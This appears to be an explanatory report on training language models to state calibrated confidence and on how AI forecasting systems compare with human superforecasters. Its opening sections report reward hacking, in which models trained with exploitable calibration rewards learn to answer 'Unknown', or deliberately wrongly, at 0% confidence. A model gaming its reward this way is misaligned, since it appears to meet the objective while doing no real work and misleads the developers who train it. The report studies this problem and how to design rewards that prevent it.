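The reward needs its correctness term. With only the negative Brier loss as the reward, an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct and is given with 70% confidence scores −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. When Damani and colleagues used this reward on a model that had already learned to answer well, the model soon produced empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

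Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). Honest reporting then earns

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

on average. With a 30% chance of being right, this comes to 0.30 − 0.61, or about −0.31. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose at 0% confidence and earn 0. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under three schemes. The middle one is RLCR with twice the penalty for miscalibration.

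| Chance of being right | RLCR | RLCR, penalty doubled | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The model earns more by giving up wherever the number is negative, which is below 50% with the doubled penalty and below about 65% with the logarithmic one.

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this problem. If a model reports honestly, a slightly higher chance of being right changes its expected reward in proportion to how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one at that confidence. Right answers must therefore earn at least as much as wrong ones at every confidence level. With a proper scoring rule, the difference is smallest at 0% confidence, so checking that level is enough. Under RLCR, right and wrong answers at 0% both earn 0, which just meets the requirement.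 With the doubled penalty, a right answer at 0% earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, which fails it. The logarithmic penalty fails for any finite reward for correctness, because the penalty for a right answer at 0% is infinite.

A developer can still use the logarithmic score by shrinking the penalty and keeping the model's confidence away from 0% and 100%. Tan and colleagues multiplied the penalty by about 0.19, which removes the incentive to prefer less likely answers except when the chance of being right is below 1 in 203. They saw no sign that models exploited this version of the score.

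Rewards that pass the test can be understood in terms of a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A contestant should answer only if the chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. Tan and colleagues take this quiz from work by Kalai and colleagues, and prove that averaging its score over many thresholds always produces a reward that a model can't exploit. RLCR is the case in which threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*). Stating 60% confidence amounts to answering every quiz with a threshold below 60% and declining the rest.

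### Do models find the exploit?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with several of these rewards. In one set of questions, the model had to find the answer in a collection of texts from which the researchers had removed two at random, which made the questions harder when the missing texts were relevant. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after training.

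| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR, penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Compared with training for correctness only, the doubled penalty reduced the model's right answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The logarithmic penalty reduced them by 68% and 90%. The pattern of larger losses on hard questions is weaker in percentage points, because the model had fewer right answers to lose there. The proportional losses still fit the theory that the model gives up mainly where its chance of success is low. Late in training, some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

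On a set of difficult math problems, both exploitable rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. But when the model had all the texts it needed, neither reduced accuracy by much more than one percentage point. Damani and colleagues also trained a larger model with a logarithmic penalty and saw no sign of deliberate wrong answers. Its accuracy on questions with supporting texts was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary RLCR.

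The exploit did appear in a game designed to make it attractive. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time. With the Brier penalty, it kept making real predictions, 34% of which were right, and its calibration error was 2 points. An exploitable reward may therefore do no harm for a long time if the model usually has a good chance of being right, or if it rarely gives invalid answers and so never learns that they earn a higher reward.

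Even rewards that a model can't exploit may have different effects in practice. RLCR penalizes overstating a probability by 20 points as much as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalize one error more than the other. All of these rewards are highest on average when a model reports its honest probability, so a perfectly trained model would behave the same under any of them. But real models were generally more overconfident when trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less.

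One reward that punished overconfidence heavily also lowered accuracy, which the theory doesn't predict. The model trained with it got 33% of the easier problems in the difficult math collection right, compared with 53% after training for correctness only. This may be because the expected reward for a modest chance of success is small. A 30% chance earns only 0.05 on average under this reward, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under the standard reward.

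### Other targets for the model's confidence

RLCR compares each stated confidence with the result of a single attempt. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, RLCR pushes its confidence toward 100% after the six successes and toward 0% after the two failures. These pushes balance at 75% if the model can't distinguish its correct attempts from its incorrect ones, but each push is a noisy signal of the right confidence.

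*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. Before reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so it can at best estimate how often it would succeed. CALIBER compares this first number with the share of the model's attempts at the question that were right. After answering, the model can also judge that particular answer, so CALIBER compares the second number with whether the answer was right. The reward depends on both comparisons and on the answer's correctness.

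The first number was hard to train. The training algorithm reinforces attempts that score better than the model's other attempts at the same question. Those attempts all have the same 75% target, so if the model states similar first numbers each time, the scores for those numbers barely differ and the other rewards largely determine which attempts are reinforced. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained only the first number for the first 400 of 500 steps in their smaller model, and for the first 100 in their larger one.

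*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method that takes its training target from the spread of the model's own answers.

1. The model answers each training question several times. A program represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and computes an entropy from how similar the lists are. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and 0.69 if they divide evenly between two unrelated meanings.
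2. Using questions with known answers, the researchers fit a curve that turns the entropy into a probability that the model is wrong.
3. The model sees the question and one of its own answers, reflects briefly, and states the probability that the answer is wrong. Its reward is 1 minus the gap between this number and the probability from step 2, with any gap under five points counting as five.

The plain gap between the model's stated confidence and the target works here because the target is a probability, so the model does best by matching it. The gap would not be a proper score against a right-or-wrong outcome. The model also can't gain by answering wrongly, since the answer is fixed before the confidence training begins. But every answer to a question has the same target, so the target can't reflect a mistake in one particular answer.

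Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train a model so that agreement among its sampled answers becomes a better guide to whether it is right, without asking it for a number. In addition to the usual reward, a right answer receives the share of the model's other answers that agree with it, while a wrong answer receives the share that disagree. Suppose eight replies to the Olympics question include five for Oslo, which is correct, two for Helsinki and one for Cortina. Each Oslo reply agrees with four of the other seven and receives an extra 0.57. Each Helsinki reply disagrees with six and receives 0.86, and the Cortina reply disagrees with all seven and receives 1. The aim is for right answers to agree with each other and wrong answers to vary, so that the model doesn't look certain of an error by repeating it.

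Models can also exploit this extra reward. When Yu and colleagues used it alone, accuracy fell to about 3%. When they combined it with the usual reward, they raised its weight from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At a weight of 1.2, if only one of eight answers is right, it earns 1 in total, while a wrong answer that none of the others repeats earns 1.2. Right answers are sure to earn more than wrong ones only if at least three of the eight are right. This may be one reason the method lost some accuracy on the difficult questions used in training.

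Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, use a simpler reward called C3RL. The model states a confidence from 1 to 10, and anything above 5 counts as certain. It gets a bonus for being certain and right or uncertain and wrong, and is penalized otherwise. It also gets extra reward for correctly answering a question it failed ten times out of ten before training, and a penalty for missing one it had always got right. The calibration bonus is the same for a 6 as for a 10, but Yang and colleagues report that C3RL produced a finer range of numbers than RLCR, which tended toward 1 or 10 in their tests.

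*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by training a model to give several answers with a probability for each. In a medical example, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the probabilities. If a question has only one right answer, the probabilities must also add up to no more than 100%. This trains the model to spread probability over the alternatives, which the prompts in the previous section were meant to make models do. Puri and colleagues report that the model's sets of answers, taken as a whole, are better calibrated than those of models trained to give a single answer.

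### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The table shows calibration error in percentage points before and after training with each study's method. "7B" means a model has seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Where a study used several held-out sets, the error is the average across them.

| Study and model | Training questions | Error on similar questions | Held-out questions | Error on held-out questions |
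|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Questions with supporting texts | 53 → 3 | Trivia, science, math, common sense | 40 → 21 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Math | 39 → 10 | Trivia, science, common sense, questions with texts | 45 → 25 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Math | 21 → 3 | Science and trivia | 47 → 16 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Math | 14 → 2 | Science and trivia | 48 → 18 |
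| Jenane and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Trivia and web-search questions | 42 → 7 | School arithmetic | 32 → 3 |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Factual questions | 29 → 10 | Other factual questions | 13 → 11 |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Factual questions | 31 → 12 | Other factual questions | 24 → 11 |
| Yu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Factual questions | 26 → 10 | Other factual questions | 18 → 14 |
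| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Math, science and logic | 45 → 8 | Written exams | 28 → 12 |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Math, science and logic | 13 → 14 | Written exams | 35 → 17 |

Error on held-out questions fell in every row, so some of what the models learned carried over. In most rows, though, the remaining error was larger than on questions like those used in training. The results were also more uneven than the averages suggest, so the next table separates them for the RLCR model in the first row.

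| Question set | Share right | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions with supporting texts, similar to training) | 62% | 3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 6 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42% | 16 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 45% | 19 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86% | 20 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 30 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 34 |

The model was badly calibrated on both very easy and very hard questions. It answered 91% of the common-sense questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 9 points of its 30-point calibration error there, and most of the error must be underconfidence. By the same reasoning, most of its 34-point error on obscure facts must be overconfidence. The model trained for correctness alone had an error of only 9 points on the common-sense questions, because it was nearly always certain and happened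 to be right nine times out of ten.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the differences in the trained model's calibration error. The researchers had removed relevant texts from two-thirds of the training questions. The model got 44% of new questions prepared the same way right, with a calibration error of 8 points. It got a similar share of advanced science and competition math questions right, but its calibration error on those was at least twice as large.

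After training, the model was still overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are after calibration training. But its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than before, an improvement that training has seldom produced in people. On the held-out questions, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 54% to 68%.

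Training also made the model's probabilities for competing answers more consistent. They added up to about 100% on questions like those in training. On unfamiliar questions, the total still exceeded 100%, but by less than after standard training.

### What seems to produce the improvement

Damani and colleagues separated the effect of the reward from that of asking the model to reason about its doubts. Asking the model with standard training to reason this way reduced its calibration error on held-out questions only from 46 points to 39. Telling the RLCR model to skip that reasoning raised its error from 21 to 26. The reward therefore improved calibration much more than the reasoning did.

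They also trained a second model of the same size to judge the standard model's answers. Its calibration error was 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on held-out ones, not far from RLCR's 3 and 21. When they trained the models on math instead, RLCR had a clearer advantage on held-out questions, with an error of 25 points compared with 33. RLCR also requires running only one model instead of two.

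CALIBER's results suggest that a separate estimate made before reasoning helps with unfamiliar questions. Finlay and colleagues measured errors of 9 points on advanced science, 8 on trivia and 30 on obscure facts in their 7B model, compared with 15, 16 and 55 for their version of RLCR. They also swapped CALIBER's targets, training the first estimate to match whether one particular answer was right and the second to match the overall success rate. The swap made little difference to the 7B model on math, but it increased both models' errors on all three held-out sets. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first estimate may teach the model to notice signs of difficulty in the question itself, though they haven't tested this directly.

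The method based on the spread of answers had the most striking result. After Jenane and colleagues used it to train a model on factual questions, the model's calibration error on school arithmetic was only 3 points. The same model trained with a Brier reward had an error of 33 points, slightly worse than before training. RLCR made little difference on school arithmetic, with an error of 20 points compared with 22 for the untrained model. Jenane and colleagues' two trained models separated right from wrong arithmetic answers equally well (67%), so the advantage lies in where the confidence numbers fell on the scale. Because the study used only one held-out set, results on several more subjects would be needed to show that the advantage wasn't partly luck.

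Yu and colleagues found improvements on all nine combinations of model and held-out question set, although some were small. Their results aren't directly comparable with those for stated confidence, because they calculated confidence from 16 answers to each question. The 16 answers together used fewer tokens than RLCR's single answer with its stated confidence, but another model had to compare them in pairs to judge which meant the same thing. Four other ways of calculating confidence from the same answers gave similar improvements in almost every case, so the training seems to have changed the answers themselves.

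With the Qwen model, C3RL had lower calibration error than RLCR on every set of text questions. With the smaller Llama model, it had higher error than RLCR on two of three sets. One of those two was the set most like the training questions, where C3RL's error was 14 points, twice RLCR's.

RLCR's results also varied widely across these comparisons. On questions like those used in training, its calibration error was 3 or 10 points in the original experiments, 9 and 3 in Finlay and colleagues' models, 11 and 7 in Yang and colleagues', and between 18 and 24 in Yu and colleagues'. The models, questions and instructions differed, and in the later studies the researchers running RLCR were also proposing a rival method. If a new method is reported to halve the error, that may depend as much on how well the older method was set up as on the new idea.

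### Costs in accuracy

Most of the methods reduce accuracy only slightly on familiar questions. CALIBER's models scored 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points lower on math problems than models trained only for correctness. Yu and colleagues' method lowered average accuracy across four question sets by no more than two points, although Llama's accuracy on the training questions fell from 31% to 27%. Jenane and colleagues' method does not reduce accuracy, because the training affects only the model's estimate of its uncertainty.

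Accuracy can fall more outside the training domain. In Finlay and colleagues' tests, the 30B model trained with RLCR on math got 43% of the advanced science questions right, compared with 58% with CALIBER and 60% after training for correctness alone.

Damani and colleagues had a similar problem when they first showed their math model 500 examples of good reasoning about uncertainty. This improved its calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, versus 51% for ordinary RLCR. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Warning against this in the instructions raised accuracy to 50%. Most of the loss therefore came from a habit formed in math training rather than from lost knowledge of the other subjects.

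The most serious loss came from rewarding calibration alone. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a method that did this reduced the Llama model's accuracy on familiar questions from 37% to 13%. It also had the lowest calibration error of any method they tested there, so a comparison based only on calibration error would have ranked it first.

Training a model to give several answers can produce more correct answers overall but make the first one less accurate. Puri and colleagues' model listed three possible diagnoses for each patient, of which 0.77 were correct on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. It also wrote less than half as much text. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. A doctor listing conditions to rule out might accept that loss, but the single-answer model is better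 for someone who will read only the first diagnosis.

Better confidence estimates can also reduce the number of answers a model needs to sample. Yang and colleagues used the C3RL model's confidence to decide when to stop sampling. On unfamiliar text questions, about five answers gave the same accuracy as a majority vote among 64. Damani and colleagues found that weighting each vote by its stated confidence made majority voting more accurate.

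### How far "held-out" goes

The held-out questions in these studies differ from the training questions by very different amounts. Yu and colleagues trained on one set of short factual questions and tested on three others. Jenane and colleagues made a bigger change of subject, from trivia to arithmetic. Yang and colleagues also changed the form of the question, training their Qwen model on text and testing it on questions about images. Its calibration error on the image questions was 11 points, compared with 39 before training and 18 for RLCR. This is good evidence that calibration learned in training can carry over to questions that look quite different.

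All of these questions still had short answers that a program or another model could grade. A model trained to give calibrated confidence on such questions may not be calibrated when it estimates the chance that a long report or a plan contains a mistake. None of the tests involved an agent working through a long task, where an early error can make all the later steps wrong.

The models were also small, with 2 to 30 billion parameters, and the results don't show a simple trend with size. Finlay and colleagues' larger model had a lower calibration error than their smaller one on advanced science (2.5 points versus 9), but a higher one on trivia and obscure facts. The advanced science figure comes from only 198 questions, although the model answered each one 12 times. Today's strongest models have far more knowledge and produce much longer reasoning, so their errors may follow a different pattern.

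The clearest reason for caution is that models trained with CALIBER were still far too confident about obscure facts, where users most need a warning. Finlay and colleagues' models got only about 5% of these questions right. Training greatly reduced the calibration error, but only from 72 to 30 points in the smaller model and from 89 to 40 in the larger one.

Damani and colleagues expect that training on more varied questions would help. But those questions must have answers that can be marked, because all these methods require knowing, at some stage of training, which answers were right. For judgments that nobody can mark, a developer can't train the confidence directly and has to rely on calibration transferring from other questions. These studies have measured such transfer only between sets of questions that can be marked.

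## How well AI systems forecast real events

Forecasting questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, as it can with trivia. The answers become known later. If a model gives a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month, the bank's announcement will show whether it did. Forecasts are also closer to open-ended judgments than trivia answers are, because the forecaster has to decide what evidence to look for and how much weight to give it.

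### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks in ForecastBench (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). A program generates half of them, called dataset questions, from published data. One example is whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One was whether the United States would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

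Models released at different times answer different questions, so their Brier scores aren't directly comparable. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on that question. For market questions, the estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the price implies a 20% chance and the event happens. The difficulty is 0.8², or 0.64. A forecaster who said 30% has a Brier score of 0.49 and an adjusted score of −0.15, which means they beat the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from forecasters' results.

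In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The team projected that models would catch up around November 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was closest, with a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it were really as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the evidence that they have reached parity is weaker.

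### How FutureEval works

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a tournament called FutureEval in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions. In spring 2026 it had 297 scored questions, of which 56% were yes-or-no, 31% asked for a number and 13% were multiple-choice. Automated forecasters, or bots, had 90 minutes for each question. Ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

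Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only the questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combines each team's forecasts and compares the two teams with a logarithmic score:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

If the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%, the bots score −13 if it happens and +41 if it doesn't. The table shows the bots' average score per question.

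| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 by giving 24.6% to an outcome that the professionals gave 30%, and −0.26 by giving it 29.9%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so the gap is no evidence that the professionals were better, though it doesn't prove that the teams were equal. In spring, the 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

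Four of the ten individual professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the professional team scored better on 64% of questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, which brought the averages close together.

### Accuracy without a calibration curve

Both leaderboards rank forecasters by total score, which reveals little about calibration. For example, a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.10 could still have a typical gap of up to √0.10, or about 32 percentage points, between stated probabilities and results.

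Fitting a calibration correction to bots' forecasts from two earlier FutureEval tournaments improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. Such a correction can only remove miscalibration, so the gain suggests that the bots' probabilities were typically off by at least √0.016, or about 13 percentage points. Today's bots may be better, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) still lists overconfidence and mistakes in applying probability among their flaws. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has little reason to exaggerate these problems.

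EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The human crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that copied these probabilities would be about as well calibrated as the crowd, even if it couldn't judge uncertainty itself, but it would have nothing to copy for questions that no crowd had considered.

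### Is the comparison with people fair?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputed the claim of parity within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that ForecastBench's human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which the Good Judgment Project found to be more accurate. Newer AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty.

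The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged that this comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Much of the objection does not apply to FutureEval, where the gap nearly disappeared even though professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same week and could see one another's forecasts. Good Judgment said Metaculus's professionals were still winning by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but not in spring 2026. However, FutureEval's questions all resolve within months, so its results are weak evidence about longer forecasts.

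### Do the systems just copy the market?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with these prices at 0.994, and that 26 of 122 matched them exactly. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) therefore asks how much forecasters add beyond the price.

The table uses ForecastBench's current scale, the Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores about 50. The figures are for market questions in August 2026.

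| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models did worse with the market price in their prompts than if they had repeated it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models because it uses the market price on the due date, which their prompts did not include. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also failed to beat the older price that they were shown.

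Dominus tests Cassi and the superforecasters separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. In these tests, both beat the market (with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017). This reason for separate testing is weak for Cassi. The Institute had singled out Cassi's system because it was already leading, partly on the same questions, so its result is probably due in part to luck.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so copying doesn't make the contest between people and AI unfair. It does make a high score on market questions poor evidence of independent judgment. Dataset questions have no market price to copy, and AI systems matched superforecasters on those in May. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters by July. These questions suit AI systems, which can quickly look up past data and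 work out base rates.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market while relying heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% for an event that happens lowers the Brier loss by only 0.0064, and one correct forecast can't show that certainty was justified.

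### Leakage in tests on past events

Developers often test systems on past events because they can get results at once. These tests are valid only if the model did not learn the outcomes in training and its searches return only pages from before the event. Both conditions are hard to guarantee. In a test on events from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to use later knowledge in its forecasts, since its training data ran to January 2026. A page with an old date can also contain a later update.

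When people and AI score almost equally well, even a few search results that leak the outcome can distort the comparison. The AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If leaks lowered the average Brier score from 0.108 to nearly zero on just 3% of questions, they would account for the whole difference. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid this problem by collecting forecasts before the events.

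### What goes into a forecasting system

A forecasting system usually runs one or more language models through several steps. The bots that Metaculus builds itself work like this:

1. A search service collects recent news about the question.
2. The model reads the news and the exact rules for settling the question. It writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer.
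3. It states a probability.
4. The program repeats the forecast five times and combines the results.

Some systems add more steps. For example, Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones, discards old or irrelevant search results, and has one model review forecasts from several others.

Searching mainly improves discrimination. For example, a system that finds news of a summit's cancellation can give that summit a lower probability than others. Searching can also create false confidence if several articles repeat one mistaken report. Longer reasoning seems to improve accuracy too. In eight pairs of Metaculus bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the bot that reasoned more scored better in every pair, although all eight comparisons used the same questions.

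Combining forecasts can improve or worsen calibration. If five runs give 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 99%, the median is 75%, so the one extreme answer has little effect. But averaging can make forecasts too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that justifies 80%. Their combined evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%, but their average is still 80%. Repeated runs of one model on the same articles use the same evidence, so 80% may be right for them.

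Adding forecasters helps only if they are good. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten.

The last step is to correct the forecasts, and Metaculus's *FutureEval* summary lists recalibration and caps on extreme probabilities among the adjustments that winning bots use. A cap is a crude way to recalibrate the most extreme forecasts. Suppose a bot lowers every 99.9% forecast to 97%. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, this lowers its score by about 3 points whenever the forecast is right and raises it by about 340 whenever the forecast is wrong. The cap improves the bot's total score if more than about one in 116 of these forecasts is wrong, which can easily happen when bots misread the rules of a question.

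### Training on settled questions

Developers can also train a model to forecast. They collect questions whose answers became known after the model's original training data ended, give the model only news from before the outcome, and reward its forecasts according to what happened. A proper scoring rule rewards calibration as well as knowledge, and nobody has to write an answer key.

This kind of training has produced good results with fairly small models. Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions held out of its training, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without this training. Mantic, a forecasting company, used reinforcement learning to train an open model that matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a test on past questions. Leakage could affect both results, and neither overall score shows how much of the gain came from better calibration.

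A model may also learn patterns that suit only the questions it was trained on. In spring 2026, 67% of FutureEval's yes-or-no questions had the answer "no". A model can improve its calibration on such questions just by lowering its probabilities, much as people do after calibration training. The same adjustment would worsen its calibration on questions where most answers were "yes".

### Conditional questions

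Someone choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a certain party wins the election. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the Institute tested AI systems on such forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions.

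Conditional forecasts are slow to check because a question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, a hundred questions will yield about twenty results. But we can check immediately whether a system's answers are consistent. Suppose a system gives a party a 60% chance of winning, and gives a recession a 30% chance if the party wins and 20% if it loses. The overall chance of a recession must be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20%, or 26%. If the system gives 35% when asked directly, at least one of its numbers is wrong. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial system that forecasts both branches of a condition together to keep them consistent.

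Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns. They measured how inconsistent the answers were by the largest profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model. For example, if a model gives 60% to a stock rising and 50% to it not rising, the two can't both be right. A gambler can sell the model a bet on each outcome, for 60 cents and 50 cents, and pay out $1 on whichever one wins, keeping 10 cents. Inconsistency was substantial, and it grew when the events had more complex logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to a question could make it ten times worse. Even consistent answers can be badly calibrated.

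Researchers can use a strategy game to test conditional forecasts against outcomes. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give models a report on a game of Freeciv, in which civilizations build cities and fight wars. They then change one thing in a saved game, such as a civilization's form of government or the gold in its treasury, and play on to see what happens. All nine models tested made forecasts that were closer to the outcome, on average, when they were told about the change.

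The models still had trouble with conditional questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score barely moved (0.165, compared with 0.169 without the condition), so conditional wording alone didn't cause the problem. When the condition was a real change of government, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations, and newer models may do better. In November, the experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and a larger test was under way. It is even harder to determine whether the party's victory would *cause* the recession, because only one election result happens.

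### Distant outcomes and sudden changes

In the unchanged games, the models also forecast distant turns less accurately than near ones. Lee and colleagues asked for forecasts 30 to 210 turns ahead. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for the nearest turn and 0.264 for the farthest, which is slightly worse than always saying 50%. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the difficulty lay in forecasting.

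The models' ranges were poorly calibrated for sudden losses. The models estimated an amount of gold that a civilization's treasury had a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries fell below it. A war or a collapse can empty a treasury that has grown steadily for a hundred turns, and the models apparently gave such events too little weight.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course. The pattern also appeared in simulated epidemics. A stronger model may be better at working out the growth curve and so overestimate the chance that it will continue. Rankings based on yes-or-no questions can miss this fault. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst score of the nine models when the questions asked for a range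 of values, but another model was worst on yes-or-no questions.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters, both human and AI, have often underestimated AI progress, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and counts the forecast as a failure. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

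A single event that happens after a 5% forecast can't prove the forecast wrong, but it is some evidence against it. Consider the hypothesis that events of this kind happen 25% of the time when top forecasters say 5%. The event is five times as likely under that hypothesis, so someone who had given the hypothesis a 20% chance should now give it about 56%.

That calculation assumes we would have looked at this question whatever its outcome, but people remember surprises. If forecasters give each of twenty unrelated events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen even if the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. We therefore learn almost nothing about their calibration by picking out that event afterward.

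A series of misses in the same direction is more convincing than a single miss. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts he cites don't agree that there is a problem. Several misses in one year may share a cause, so they count for less than misses spread over several years. A fair test would list every question about AI progress before the outcomes are known, then compare the probabilities with all the results, including those where progress was slower than expected.

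In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most questions, but it lowers the probability the bots assign to rapid progress in AI. Raising every forecast about AI would correct the error only while progress keeps beating expectations. Forecasters can't infer from one miss how long that will last, and one miss is little evidence about whether their 5% forecasts on elections or interest rates are calibrated.

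## Long answers that contain many claims

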